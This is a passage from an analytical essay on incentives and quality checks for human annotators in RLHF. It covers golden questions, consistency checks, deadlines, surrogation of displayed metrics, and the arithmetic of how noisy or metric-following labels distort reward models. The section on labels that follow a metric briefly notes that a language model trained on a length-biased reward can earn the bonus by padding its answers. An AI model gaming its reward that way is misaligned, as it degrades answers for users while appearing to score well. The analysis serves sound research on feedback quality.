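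These failures cost the company money because most people expect a higher average wage in return for unpredictable pay. If annotators cared only about their average pay, the company would lose nothing. A companion paper, *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), shows that paying in proportion to the test score works better as n grows. With proportional pay, the company's loss compared with perfect monitoring falls as 1/n, so quadrupling the number of questions cuts it to a quarter. With a pass-or-fail bonus, going from 100 questions to 400 cuts the loss only to a bit less than half. But proportional pay gives the company less control over how careful annotators choose to be.

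Both papers assume that annotators know the payment rule and can adjust their effort precisely. A worker who does not know how the company scores them cannot aim just above a threshold. Keeping the rule secret might therefore make workers more careful than the theory predicts, but it also prevents honest workers from telling what they are doing wrong.

### Which questions make good tests

The theory implies that golden questions should have nearly certain answers. If careful people split evenly on a question, p is 0.5, and annotators have a 50 percent chance of giving the expected answer however committed they are, so their answers don't show their level of commitment. If p is 0.6, even a fully committed annotator gives the expected answer only 60 percent of the time. The other 40 percent of that annotator's answers are honest minority opinions and should not lead to a lost bonus.

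Golden questions also have to look like ordinary ones. Annotators who can recognise the tests can answer those carefully and guess the rest. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of golden questions, or up to a hundred, because annotators who try to identify the tests can do so more easily when the set is small.

To find suitable questions, they use an existing reward model. It predicts the probability P that people prefer the first answer, and the software selects the pairs with the highest certainty,

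2 × |1/2 − P|.

They tested this on six datasets. In most of them, the model predicted the recorded preference for more than 90 percent of the pairs in the most certain tenth. The researchers describe all six as human preference data, but GPT-4 labeled one of them, UltraFeedback.

This method rewards annotators for agreeing with a reward model, so an honest annotator loses money when the model is confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts review the selected questions, which should remove many such cases. A more basic limitation is that very easy questions mostly test whether people are paying attention, so someone could pass them all and still judge difficult answers poorly.

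### The experiment on Prolific

Liu and colleagues recruited 90 people on Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person answered nine questions about which of two responses was safer. Seven were ordinary, with fairly clear answers, and two were tests. People who got both tests right earned a bonus worth half their base pay. The researchers told everyone about the bonus and said that the tests would look similar to the other questions.

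Forty-five people were tested with two golden questions. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added sentence telling them which response to select, a common kind of attention check in surveys. The table gives accuracy on the seven ordinary questions.

| Kind of test | Passed both tests | Failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
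| Questions with an added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that real golden questions are better at picking out good annotators, but the evidence is weak. With seven questions per person, a gap of 11.1 points amounts to less than one question. By a rough calculation, the standard error of the difference between the two gaps is at least 5 points, so the observed difference of 4.1 points could easily be chance.

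A flaw in the added instructions may also have made them look worse at identifying careless annotators than they were. The researchers chose at random which response each instruction named, so an instruction could name the more harmful one. One test question asked how to use social media to make a former partner feel bad, and the instruction told people to select the response that explained how. Anyone who stuck to the main task and chose the safer response failed the test. If several careful people did this, they would raise the accuracy of the group that failed and narrow the gap between it and the group that passed.

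The experiment cannot show that the bonus made anyone more careful either, because every participant could earn one. It compares people who passed with people who failed, and those who failed may have been careless or just had different views about safety. Liu and colleagues did not train a reward model on the labels, so the effect of these differences on a trained system is unknown.

### Asking the same question twice

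For many questions about chatbot answers, no label is almost certainly right. A company can have an expert relabel some of an annotator's questions, but this check works badly when careful people disagree. Suppose 60 percent of careful people prefer the first answer, and the expert also has a 60 percent chance of preferring it. A fully committed annotator then agrees with the expert 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for someone who tosses a coin.

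In the companion paper, Liu and colleagues estimate that even an ideal expert would have to check about 100 to 500 labels per annotator in three of the four datasets they examined. If each annotator produces 1,000 labels a week and the company checks everyone weekly, experts would have to check about 10 to 50 percent of all labels, so hiring them to do the labelling might make as much sense.

They propose showing annotators some questions twice and checking whether they give the same answer. In their model,

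P(same answer) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

Here η is the commitment level, which the first paper calls θ, and δ/2 is the chance that a careful annotator answers differently the second time. If δ is 0.02, a fully committed annotator is consistent 99 percent of the time, however much people disagree about the question. The check doesn't penalize unusual opinions, because it compares each annotator's answers only with that annotator's own.

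In the model, careless people answer at random. But a careless annotator could instead follow a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer answer, and Ghafouri and colleagues warned that repeating questions cannot expose someone who is consistently wrong. The table shows what share of each kind of check different annotators would pass, based on the numbers above.

| Annotator | Golden questions (p = 0.99) | Agreement with an expert (opinion split 60–40) | Repeated questions |
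|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 99% | 52.0% | 99% |
| Careful with 80% of questions | 89% | 51.6% | 89% |
| Always tosses a coin | 50% | 50.0% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer answer | Depends how often it is right | Depends on the expert's taste | 100% |

The annotator with the rule scores higher on repeated questions than one who thinks about each answer and occasionally changes their mind, so a bonus for consistency would give people a reason to adopt such a rule. They could also remember the repeated questions and copy their first answers. These are predictions based on how the bonus is paid, and nobody seems to have measured how often real annotators do either.

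Golden questions could catch people who always choose the longer answer, if the shorter one is right often enough. A project would benefit from using both checks and choosing golden questions on which obvious shortcuts fail.

In two RLHF datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent annotators' errors were not random in direction, so they would not have simply averaged out. These results do not establish that the remaining labels were more accurate.

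### Deadlines and annotators who use AI

The Gemini rater's shorter timer gave her a clear reason to work less carefully. Most adults can read 500 words in about two minutes, so a 15-minute limit mainly restricts fact-checking. A rater who runs out of time may have to judge an answer by how confident it sounds, and could then rate a fluent false answer above a cautious correct one.

That is an inference, because her account documents the deadline but does not compare her ratings from before and after it changed. Ten of Google's AI trainers told the Guardian they were disillusioned with their jobs, citing tighter deadlines, isolation and a feeling that the product was not safe. Their complaints are credible evidence about working conditions, but people who agree to speak to a reporter may be unhappier than their colleagues.

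There is more direct evidence that some annotators use AI to do their work. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, cites a finding by the news site 404 Media that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for doing this. It is unclear how common the practice is or whether deadlines contributed to it.

The usual checks would probably miss many annotators who use chatbots to answer. A good language model can correctly answer questions whose answers are nearly certain, give similar answers when a question is repeated, and finish well before the timer runs out. An annotator who pastes every question into a chatbot could therefore outscore an honest colleague while supplying none of the human judgment the company is paying for. Asking for written reasons, as the Community Alignment project did, would not help much, because a chatbot can write those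 too.

Evidence about how often people cheat is otherwise thin. Liu and colleagues introduce the problem with a Reddit post by someone who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier, an annotation platform, and complained that others tried to "cheat and scam the system". They also cite studies in which noise often exceeded 20 percent of preference labels. Honest disagreement can be indistinguishable from noise when there is no correct answer to check the labels against, so that figure does not measure cheating.

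### Annotators under strain

Working conditions could also change people's judgments without anyone trying to cheat. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that annotators who work under sustained stress or read a lot of distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. They call such a lasting change a rater state shift.

Such a shift would not average out as random carelessness does. Suppose 20 percent of labels come from annotators in this state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. The overall share of labels favoring that answer rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 percentage points, however many labels the company collects. Agreement checks could miss the shift if colleagues with the same employer and schedule shifted together.

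Shared conditions would also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and the judgments within each group have a correlation of 0.1. Dividing 1,000 by 1 + 199 × 0.1 gives about 48, so the 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators would.

All these numbers are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for an audit, but did not measure any real annotators. The evidence of psychological strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers.

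Their planned pilot study would not measure annotators either. It would give 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral, to three versions of Tulu 3 and measure how quickly and strongly the replies offer validation. This would test whether the measurements work, but it could not show that stressed annotators caused any difference, particularly as some of the preference ratings came from GPT-4o.

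Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's most direct prediction is that annotators' preference for validating answers grows as they see more distressing content. Testing this requires records of who labelled what and when, which only companies have. The two also propose looking for sudden changes in labels around events such as new guidelines. Researchers could use the same records and method to study the effect of deadlines. If a company halved its time limit on a known date, they could compare labels for similar questions from just before and just after the change, then train a reward model on each set.

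## When watching a metric lowers the quality of the learned reward

Whether a visible metric helps or harms depends mainly on whether the work that raises the number also improves the feedback, and whether people do that work in addition to careful judging or instead of it. Economists studied the same problem in employees long before people trained agents with human feedback, and their models apply to trainers with small changes.

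### Workers with several tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered workers whose employer can measure only part of what they do. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and good writing.

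In the model, a worker divides their attention between two tasks, and an hour of work is equally tiring on either. People also enjoy working up to a point, so someone on a fixed wage still does some work and will divide it however the employer asks. A bonus for the measured task ends this cooperation, because the tasks are equally tiring and even a small bonus is a reason to spend every hour on the measured one. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract has no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this is why people who hire a builder to remodel their home rarely offer a bonus for finishing on time, since they can measure lateness but not courtesy or attention to detail.

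The advice changes if one task makes the other easier. For example, an annotator who has to write a reason for each choice must first read both answers, so rewarding written reasons could also improve the choices, as long as the annotator doesn't use a chatbot to write them.

### A trainer who cares about the task and the number

Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, describes a simpler model that makes the effect of a metric easy to calculate. Suppose an annotator divides their effort between judging answers carefully (a₁) and searching the queue for easy items (a₂), while a dashboard shows how many items they have finished. The true value of the work, meaning how much it improves the learned reward, is

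f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂,

and the metric is

g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂.

The annotator's disutility from effort is ½(a₁² + a₂²), so each activity gets more tiring the more of it they do, but doing one does not make the other more tiring.

The worker in Gibbons's model cares only about pay. Most trainers presumably also care about the task, so let m be the weight they put on true value and b the weight they put on the metric. They choose the effort that maximises

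m(f·a) + b(g·a) − ½(a₁² + a₂²).

The solution is a = mf + bg, and the value of their work is

f·a = m|f|² + b(f·g).

The first term is what the annotator would have achieved without the metric. The metric adds the second term, whose sign depends on f·g = f₁g₁ + f₂g₂. If f·g is positive, watching the metric makes the work more valuable. If f·g is zero, the annotator does extra work that achieves nothing, but the useful work continues as before. An unrelated metric is therefore harmless, provided people can add effort without taking it from other work.

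Annotators on a timer can't do that. We can model their fixed amount of effort by requiring that a₁² + a₂² = 1. The annotator then divides effort in the same proportions as before but scales it to fit. Let m = 1 and f = (1, 0), so that only careful judging has value, and let g = (0.6, 0.8), so that judging raises the metric but searching for easy items raises it more. At b = 1, the annotator would like to choose (1.6, 0.8), which has length √(1.6² + 0.8²) = 1.79. Scaling this to length 1 gives (0.89, 0.45), with a value of 0.89. The table also includes an unrelated metric, g = (0, 1).

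| Weight on the metric (b) | Related metric, effort can grow | Related metric, fixed effort | Unrelated metric, effort can grow | Unrelated metric, fixed effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.32 |

Showing trainers the same related metric nearly triples the value of their work when they can put in more effort, but cuts it by a quarter when their effort is fixed. A metric that helps volunteers with a free week could therefore reduce the value of the work when shown on a dashboard to contractors who have 15 minutes per item.

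The gradual decline depends on the assumption that each activity gets more tiring the longer the annotator does it, regardless of time spent on the other. If effort is instead a fixed number of interchangeable hours, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the annotator spends every hour on careful judging until b reaches 5, then switches entirely to easy items, and the value drops from 1 to 0. Real annotators probably fall between these two cases.

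In the image-search experiment, people who saw the accuracy graph worked longer, but their models were no better. This resembles the case where the metric is unrelated and effort can grow, though the match is only suggestive because nobody measured f or g for that task.

### Why correlation is a poor guide to a metric

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk, rather than by how well it has tracked good work in the past, which would be a natural way to choose a metric. In Gibbons's model, distortion corresponds to the angle between f and g, and risk corresponds to the luck that moves the metric regardless of what the worker does.

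A distorted metric can still correlate strongly with value if the same outside factor affects both. Gibbons gives the example of a division's earnings and the company's share price. Both rise and fall with the economy, but a manager paid on earnings has no reason to invest for the long run. Agreement between annotators has the same weakness. Both agreement and accuracy are higher on easy questions, so past records could show a strong correlation between them even if annotators who tried to raise their agreement would only be guessing what their colleagues will say.

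The cosine of the angle θ between f and g is a better guide. It is 1 if the metric rewards activities in proportion to how much they matter, and 0 if the metric is unrelated to the task. In the example above it is 0.6. If a worker cares only about the metric and the employer sets the best possible bonus, the value of the work minus the cost of the effort is cos²θ of its maximum, or 36 percent in this example. In practice, a team can estimate the angle only by watching what people do when they try to raise the number.

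### How more feedback can make an agent worse

In the Tetris experiment, the uncertainty group pressed far more keys, and their agents scored lower on average. If the difference in scores was real, the unrelated metric in the table could explain it only if effort was fixed. If effort can grow, value falls only when f·g is negative, meaning the activities people add to move the metric do net harm.

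An uncertainty bar could lower the quality of the learned reward if guessing is easy. Suppose a careful key press improves the learned reward by 1 unit and a guess worsens it by 0.3, while each shortens the bar by 1. If guessing took as much effort as judging, f·g would be 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the bar would help. But guessing is easier. If a given number of guesses takes a quarter as much effort as the same number of careful presses, a trainer with m = 1 makes 1 + b careful presses and 4(b − 0.3) guesses, or no guesses if b is below 0.3.

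| Weight on the bar (b) | Careful presses | Guesses | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 3 | 6.8 | 0.96 |

Once the trainer has started to guess, each further unit of b adds one careful press, worth 1, and four guesses, which together lose 1.2. Measured in units of equal effort, f·g is therefore 1 − 1.2 = −0.2.

A trainer with a mild interest in the bar therefore teaches better than one who can't see it, and only a trainer who cares a lot about it teaches worse. This might help explain why agents in the uncertainty group varied so much. The numbers are invented, though. A guess also does less harm if the agent has already learned a lot from honest feedback.

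### Why people chase numbers that earn them nothing

Nobody paid the Tetris trainers to shorten a bar, so b should have been close to zero. One reason it might not be is what accounting researchers call surrogation, which means treating a measure as if it were the goal it stands for (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012, *Lost in Translation*). For example, a manager who wants satisfied customers may come to act as if the survey score were the goal.

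Choi and colleagues draw on attribute substitution, a psychological theory that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. Here, the hard question is whether the agent is learning to play well, and the easier one is whether the bar is getting shorter.

In the model, surrogation does more damage than a strong interest in the metric, because the trainer pursues the metric in place of the goal rather than alongside it. A trainer who fully mistakes g for f chooses a = mg, and the value of their work is m(f·g). With the related metric from earlier, value falls from 1 to 0.6, even though effort can grow. With the unrelated metric it falls to 0, so the result that an unrelated metric does no harm holds only for trainers who remember that it is unrelated.

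In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found that participants acting as managers were more prone to surrogation when their pay depended on one measure of a strategy rather than several.

In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) compared pay tied to a measure with fixed pay. Eighty online workers played the manager of a city's water treatment plant who had to cut costs. They chose among nine ways of treating the water. All nine were within the acceptable range for safety, but the options that saved more money lowered the water's quality. Half the workers received a fixed payment worth $5, and the other half received 20 percent of the plant's savings. On a scale where higher numbers meant larger savings, the average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with pay tied to savings.

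The difference is large, about one standard deviation, but it may not be surrogation. Participants on performance pay earned more by choosing worse water, so they could have understood that savings were not the whole goal and taken the money anyway. In terms of the model, the experiment can't distinguish a high b from a confusion of g with f. Telling half the participants that the city council was rigid about savings and the other half that it was flexible made no significant difference (p = 0.345).

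Displayed metrics usually involve no such payment, so the most relevant evidence comes from *Surrogation*, an experimental paper that appears to have become *Surrogation fundamentals* (2022). It found that the presence of a measure was enough to make managers surrogate, even if their pay did not depend on it. It also found support for the theory that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the goal apart. A brain-imaging study, *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, found that longer response times and greater brain activity were correlated with less surrogation. This fits the theory, but people who think longer may differ in other ways. If the theory is right, tight deadlines should make annotators rely more on the displayed metric.

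All these experiments concern business decisions, and none of them trained a machine on the participants' choices. They make it plausible that an unpaid trainer would try to improve a displayed metric, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Random errors in pairwise labels

When annotators compare pairs of answers, the effect of bad labels on a reward model depends on whether the errors are random or systematic.

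Suppose 80 percent of careful people prefer answer A to answer B. Under the usual preference model, the gap between the two rewards equals the log-odds of the choice, ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39. If a quarter of the labels are coin flips, like the random key presses of the simulated Tetris trainers, the share for A becomes

0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 72.5 percent,

and the learned gap shrinks to ln(0.725/0.275) = 0.97.

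Answer A still wins, because random labels pull every preference towards 50 percent but never past it. With enough data, the order of any two answers therefore stays the same, but it takes about 2.2 times as many labels to establish with the same confidence that people prefer A.

Random labels also make the reward gaps inconsistent with each other. If 80 percent of people prefer A to B and 80 percent prefer B to C, each reward gap is 1.386. The preference model adds them to get a gap of 2.77 between A and C, which implies that 94 percent prefer A to C. If a quarter of the labels are random, the gap between A and C appears as 1.59, while the two smaller gaps add up to 1.94. No set of rewards fits all three comparisons, so the reward model can only approximate them. Large gaps shrink the most. A preference of 99 percent appears as 87 percent, which could make a disastrous answer look merely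 poor.

Carelessness need not take this form. Liu and colleagues also describe an annotator whose commitment θ multiplies the reward gap:

P(person chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ(R(A) − R(B)))).

With θ = 0.7, a true preference of 80 percent again appears as 72.5 percent, but one of 99 percent appears as 96 percent instead of 87. This annotator reads quickly and misses small differences, while the one who sometimes flips a coin also gets obvious cases wrong. Reading quickly does less harm because it shrinks every gap between rewards by the same factor, which a developer can correct by rescaling them.

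Random errors can still be harmful. Liu and colleagues cite several recent studies in which noisy or flipped labels made the trained language model significantly worse.

### Labels that follow a metric

Now suppose 40 percent of annotators choose whichever answer scores higher on a displayed metric, and for this pair the metric favours B. The share for A becomes

0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0 = 48 percent.

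The reward model learns that B is slightly better, and more labels only make it more certain. If a fraction p of careful people prefer A, the model ranks B above A once the share of labels that follow the metric exceeds 1 − 0.5/p.

| True preference for A | A quarter of labels random | A quarter follow a metric that favours B | Share of metric-followers that reverses the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
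| 55% | 53.8% | 41.3% | 9% |
| 60% | 57.5% | 45.0% | 17% |
| 80% | 72.5% | 60.0% | 38% |
| 95% | 83.8% | 71.3% | 47% |

Feedback on close questions is the easiest to distort, and these are also the questions where an unsure annotator is most likely to look at the metric.

The damage is hard to find in summary figures. Suppose the true preference for the better answer is 80 percent in every pair, and the metric favours that answer in three-quarters of them. If 40 percent of annotators follow the metric, the better answer gets 88 percent of the labels when the metric is right and 48 percent when it is wrong, an average of 78 percent. A team that checked only the average would see a fall from 80 to 78 percent, which is smaller than the fall to 72.5 percent that coin flips cause. It might even keep the annotators who follow the metric and dismiss those who flip coins, although the coin flips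 would not have changed the rankings.

The error also spreads to answers that nobody has labelled. Suppose careful annotators would split evenly on a pair of answers, but 40 percent of annotators follow the metric instead. The answer that scores higher on the metric then gets 70 percent of the labels, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.85. If the metric depends on something the reward model can detect, such as length, the model will give a similar bonus to long answers in general. A language model trained on that reward can then earn the bonus by padding its answers.

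### Removing the metric or giving it to someone else

The simplest remedy is to hide the metric from trainers. This should lower b and make trainers less likely to substitute the metric for the goal. The drawback is losing the motivation the metric provided, which can be substantial, since Tetris trainers who saw either graph trained for longer.

If the project needs the number, software can often use it in place of the trainers. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies that an employer should put easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another. In training, software would handle coverage by choosing which cases to show, and people would only judge them. Christiano and colleagues' software already worked this way when it picked the pairs on which its reward predictors disagreed. But this doesn't guarantee better training, because the images that CueFlik selected for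 being uncertain gave its users no significant benefit.

A company could also hire people who care more about the task. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) makes this argument about managers. In its model, strong incentives draw managers towards whatever the company measures well, and choosing managers who care about the neglected part of the job offsets this. In the fixed-effort example, only the ratio of b to m matters, so an annotator with b = 3 achieves 0.89 if m is 3, compared with 0.76 if m is 1. However, it is hard to measure how much applicants care about the task, and they have an incentive to say they do.

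### Metrics that improve only when labels are right

A better metric makes a smaller angle with the task. If g were (0.90, 0.44) instead of (0.6, 0.8), an annotator with fixed effort and b = 3 would achieve 0.94 instead of 0.76. The best evidence for this remedy is that seeing sample runs of a robot helped people teach it, although the runs showed specific failures as well as a measure of success. The Tetris score graph was also closely aligned with the task, but the improvement in the group that saw it was not significant.

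Such metrics require an independent way to measure whether the system has improved, and projects that rely on human feedback often lack one. The metrics also tend to respond slowly, as the Tetris score graph did.

A possible compromise is to display how often the agent correctly predicts the trainer's next judgment. Random feedback would not raise this number, because the agent could not predict it. The software would have to hide each prediction until the trainer had answered, or trainers might copy it. It would also have to subtract the agreement expected by chance, as some peer prediction rules do, since a trainer who approved of everything would otherwise score 100 percent. Even then, the metric would reward consistency rather than correctness, so a trainer who always preferred the longer answer would score well.

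### A "no opinion" option

People who have no opinion need a way to say so. Suppose that in 1,000 comparisons, the quarter who would have chosen at random choose "no opinion" instead, and the software discards their responses. The remaining 750 labels reflect the true 80 percent preference for one answer, and they establish which answer people prefer as reliably as about 1,660 labels that include the random choices.

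A screen needs both an "equally good" option and a separate option for annotators with no opinion. Christiano and colleagues counted "equally good" as half a vote for each clip, which is right for people who have compared the clips and found them equal. But if the 250 annotators with no opinion choose it, the share for A is still 72.5 percent.

A "no opinion" option must also improve whatever metric the trainer is watching. In Tetris, pressing a "no opinion" key would have to shorten the uncertainty bar, but then the bar would no longer show how much the trainer had taught the agent.

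For annotators paid per item, "no opinion" is the quickest way to earn money. A company could pay less for it or limit its use, but either would push honest people back towards guessing. The option would also leave hard cases with fewer labels, so the reward model might be least reliable on the cases people found hardest to judge. The experiments on Tetris, image search and paid labelling did not test whether the option reduces metric-chasing, so the case for it rests on the arithmetic.

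### Several measures

Choi and colleagues' result suggests that people are less likely to mistake a measure for the goal when they are paid on more than one measure. Gibbons's model gives another reason to use several metrics, as long as they fail in different ways. Suppose one metric is g = (0.6, 0.8) and another is (0.6, −0.8), which falls when the annotator hunts for easy items. Their average is (0.6, 0), which rewards only careful judging. Showing an average difficulty score next to the count of finished items might work this way. Adding metrics that also rise with easy items would not help.

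Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues (2006), in *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives*, found that car dealerships put the most weight on managers' performance measures that were less distorted, harder to manipulate and less subject to luck. This doesn't establish that the managers made better decisions as a result.

Every extra number also takes trainers' attention away from the answers, which matters most when their effort is fixed. If none of the displayed metrics reflects an important part of the task, adding more may only make feedback that neglects that part look well informed.

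In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement* (2013), managers who chose the strategy themselves were less likely to surrogate, or treat the measures as if they were the strategy. Deliberating about the strategy without choosing it did not help. In *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023), more flexible measurement systems reduced surrogation when the business environment was changing. Letting annotators help choose the goal might also reduce it, but only in projects that want the annotators' own views, because a company that hires people to apply its standards can't let each of them pick a different one.

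### Hidden checks and screens without the number

Golden questions could give people who want to raise a score a reason to be careful, but Liu and colleagues' experiment could not show that this happened.

Annotators are paid for the checks too, so if one item in ten is a test, each usable label costs about 11 percent more, before counting the experts' time. A displayed pass rate would also be noisy. For someone who passes 90 percent of the tests in the long run, a figure based on the last 50 would typically be off by about 4 percentage points by chance. Annotators might respond to these swings by giving whatever answer they thought the test-writers expected, even on questions where the company wanted their own opinion.

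Golden questions are too easy to show much about how a metric affects labels on close pairs. To measure that effect, a company could randomly assign some annotators to a screen without the metric, record what the other annotators' screens showed for each pair, and compare the two groups' labels. In the earlier example, A would get 80 percent of the labels from people without the metric and 48 percent from those with it. The comparison doesn't require a known correct answer, and it requires little beyond running two versions of the screen.

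Each annotator should be assigned to see the metric on every item or on none. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to use a statistic, and those people kept following it after the numbers were removed from the screen. Annotators who saw the metric on only some items might therefore apply it to the rest.
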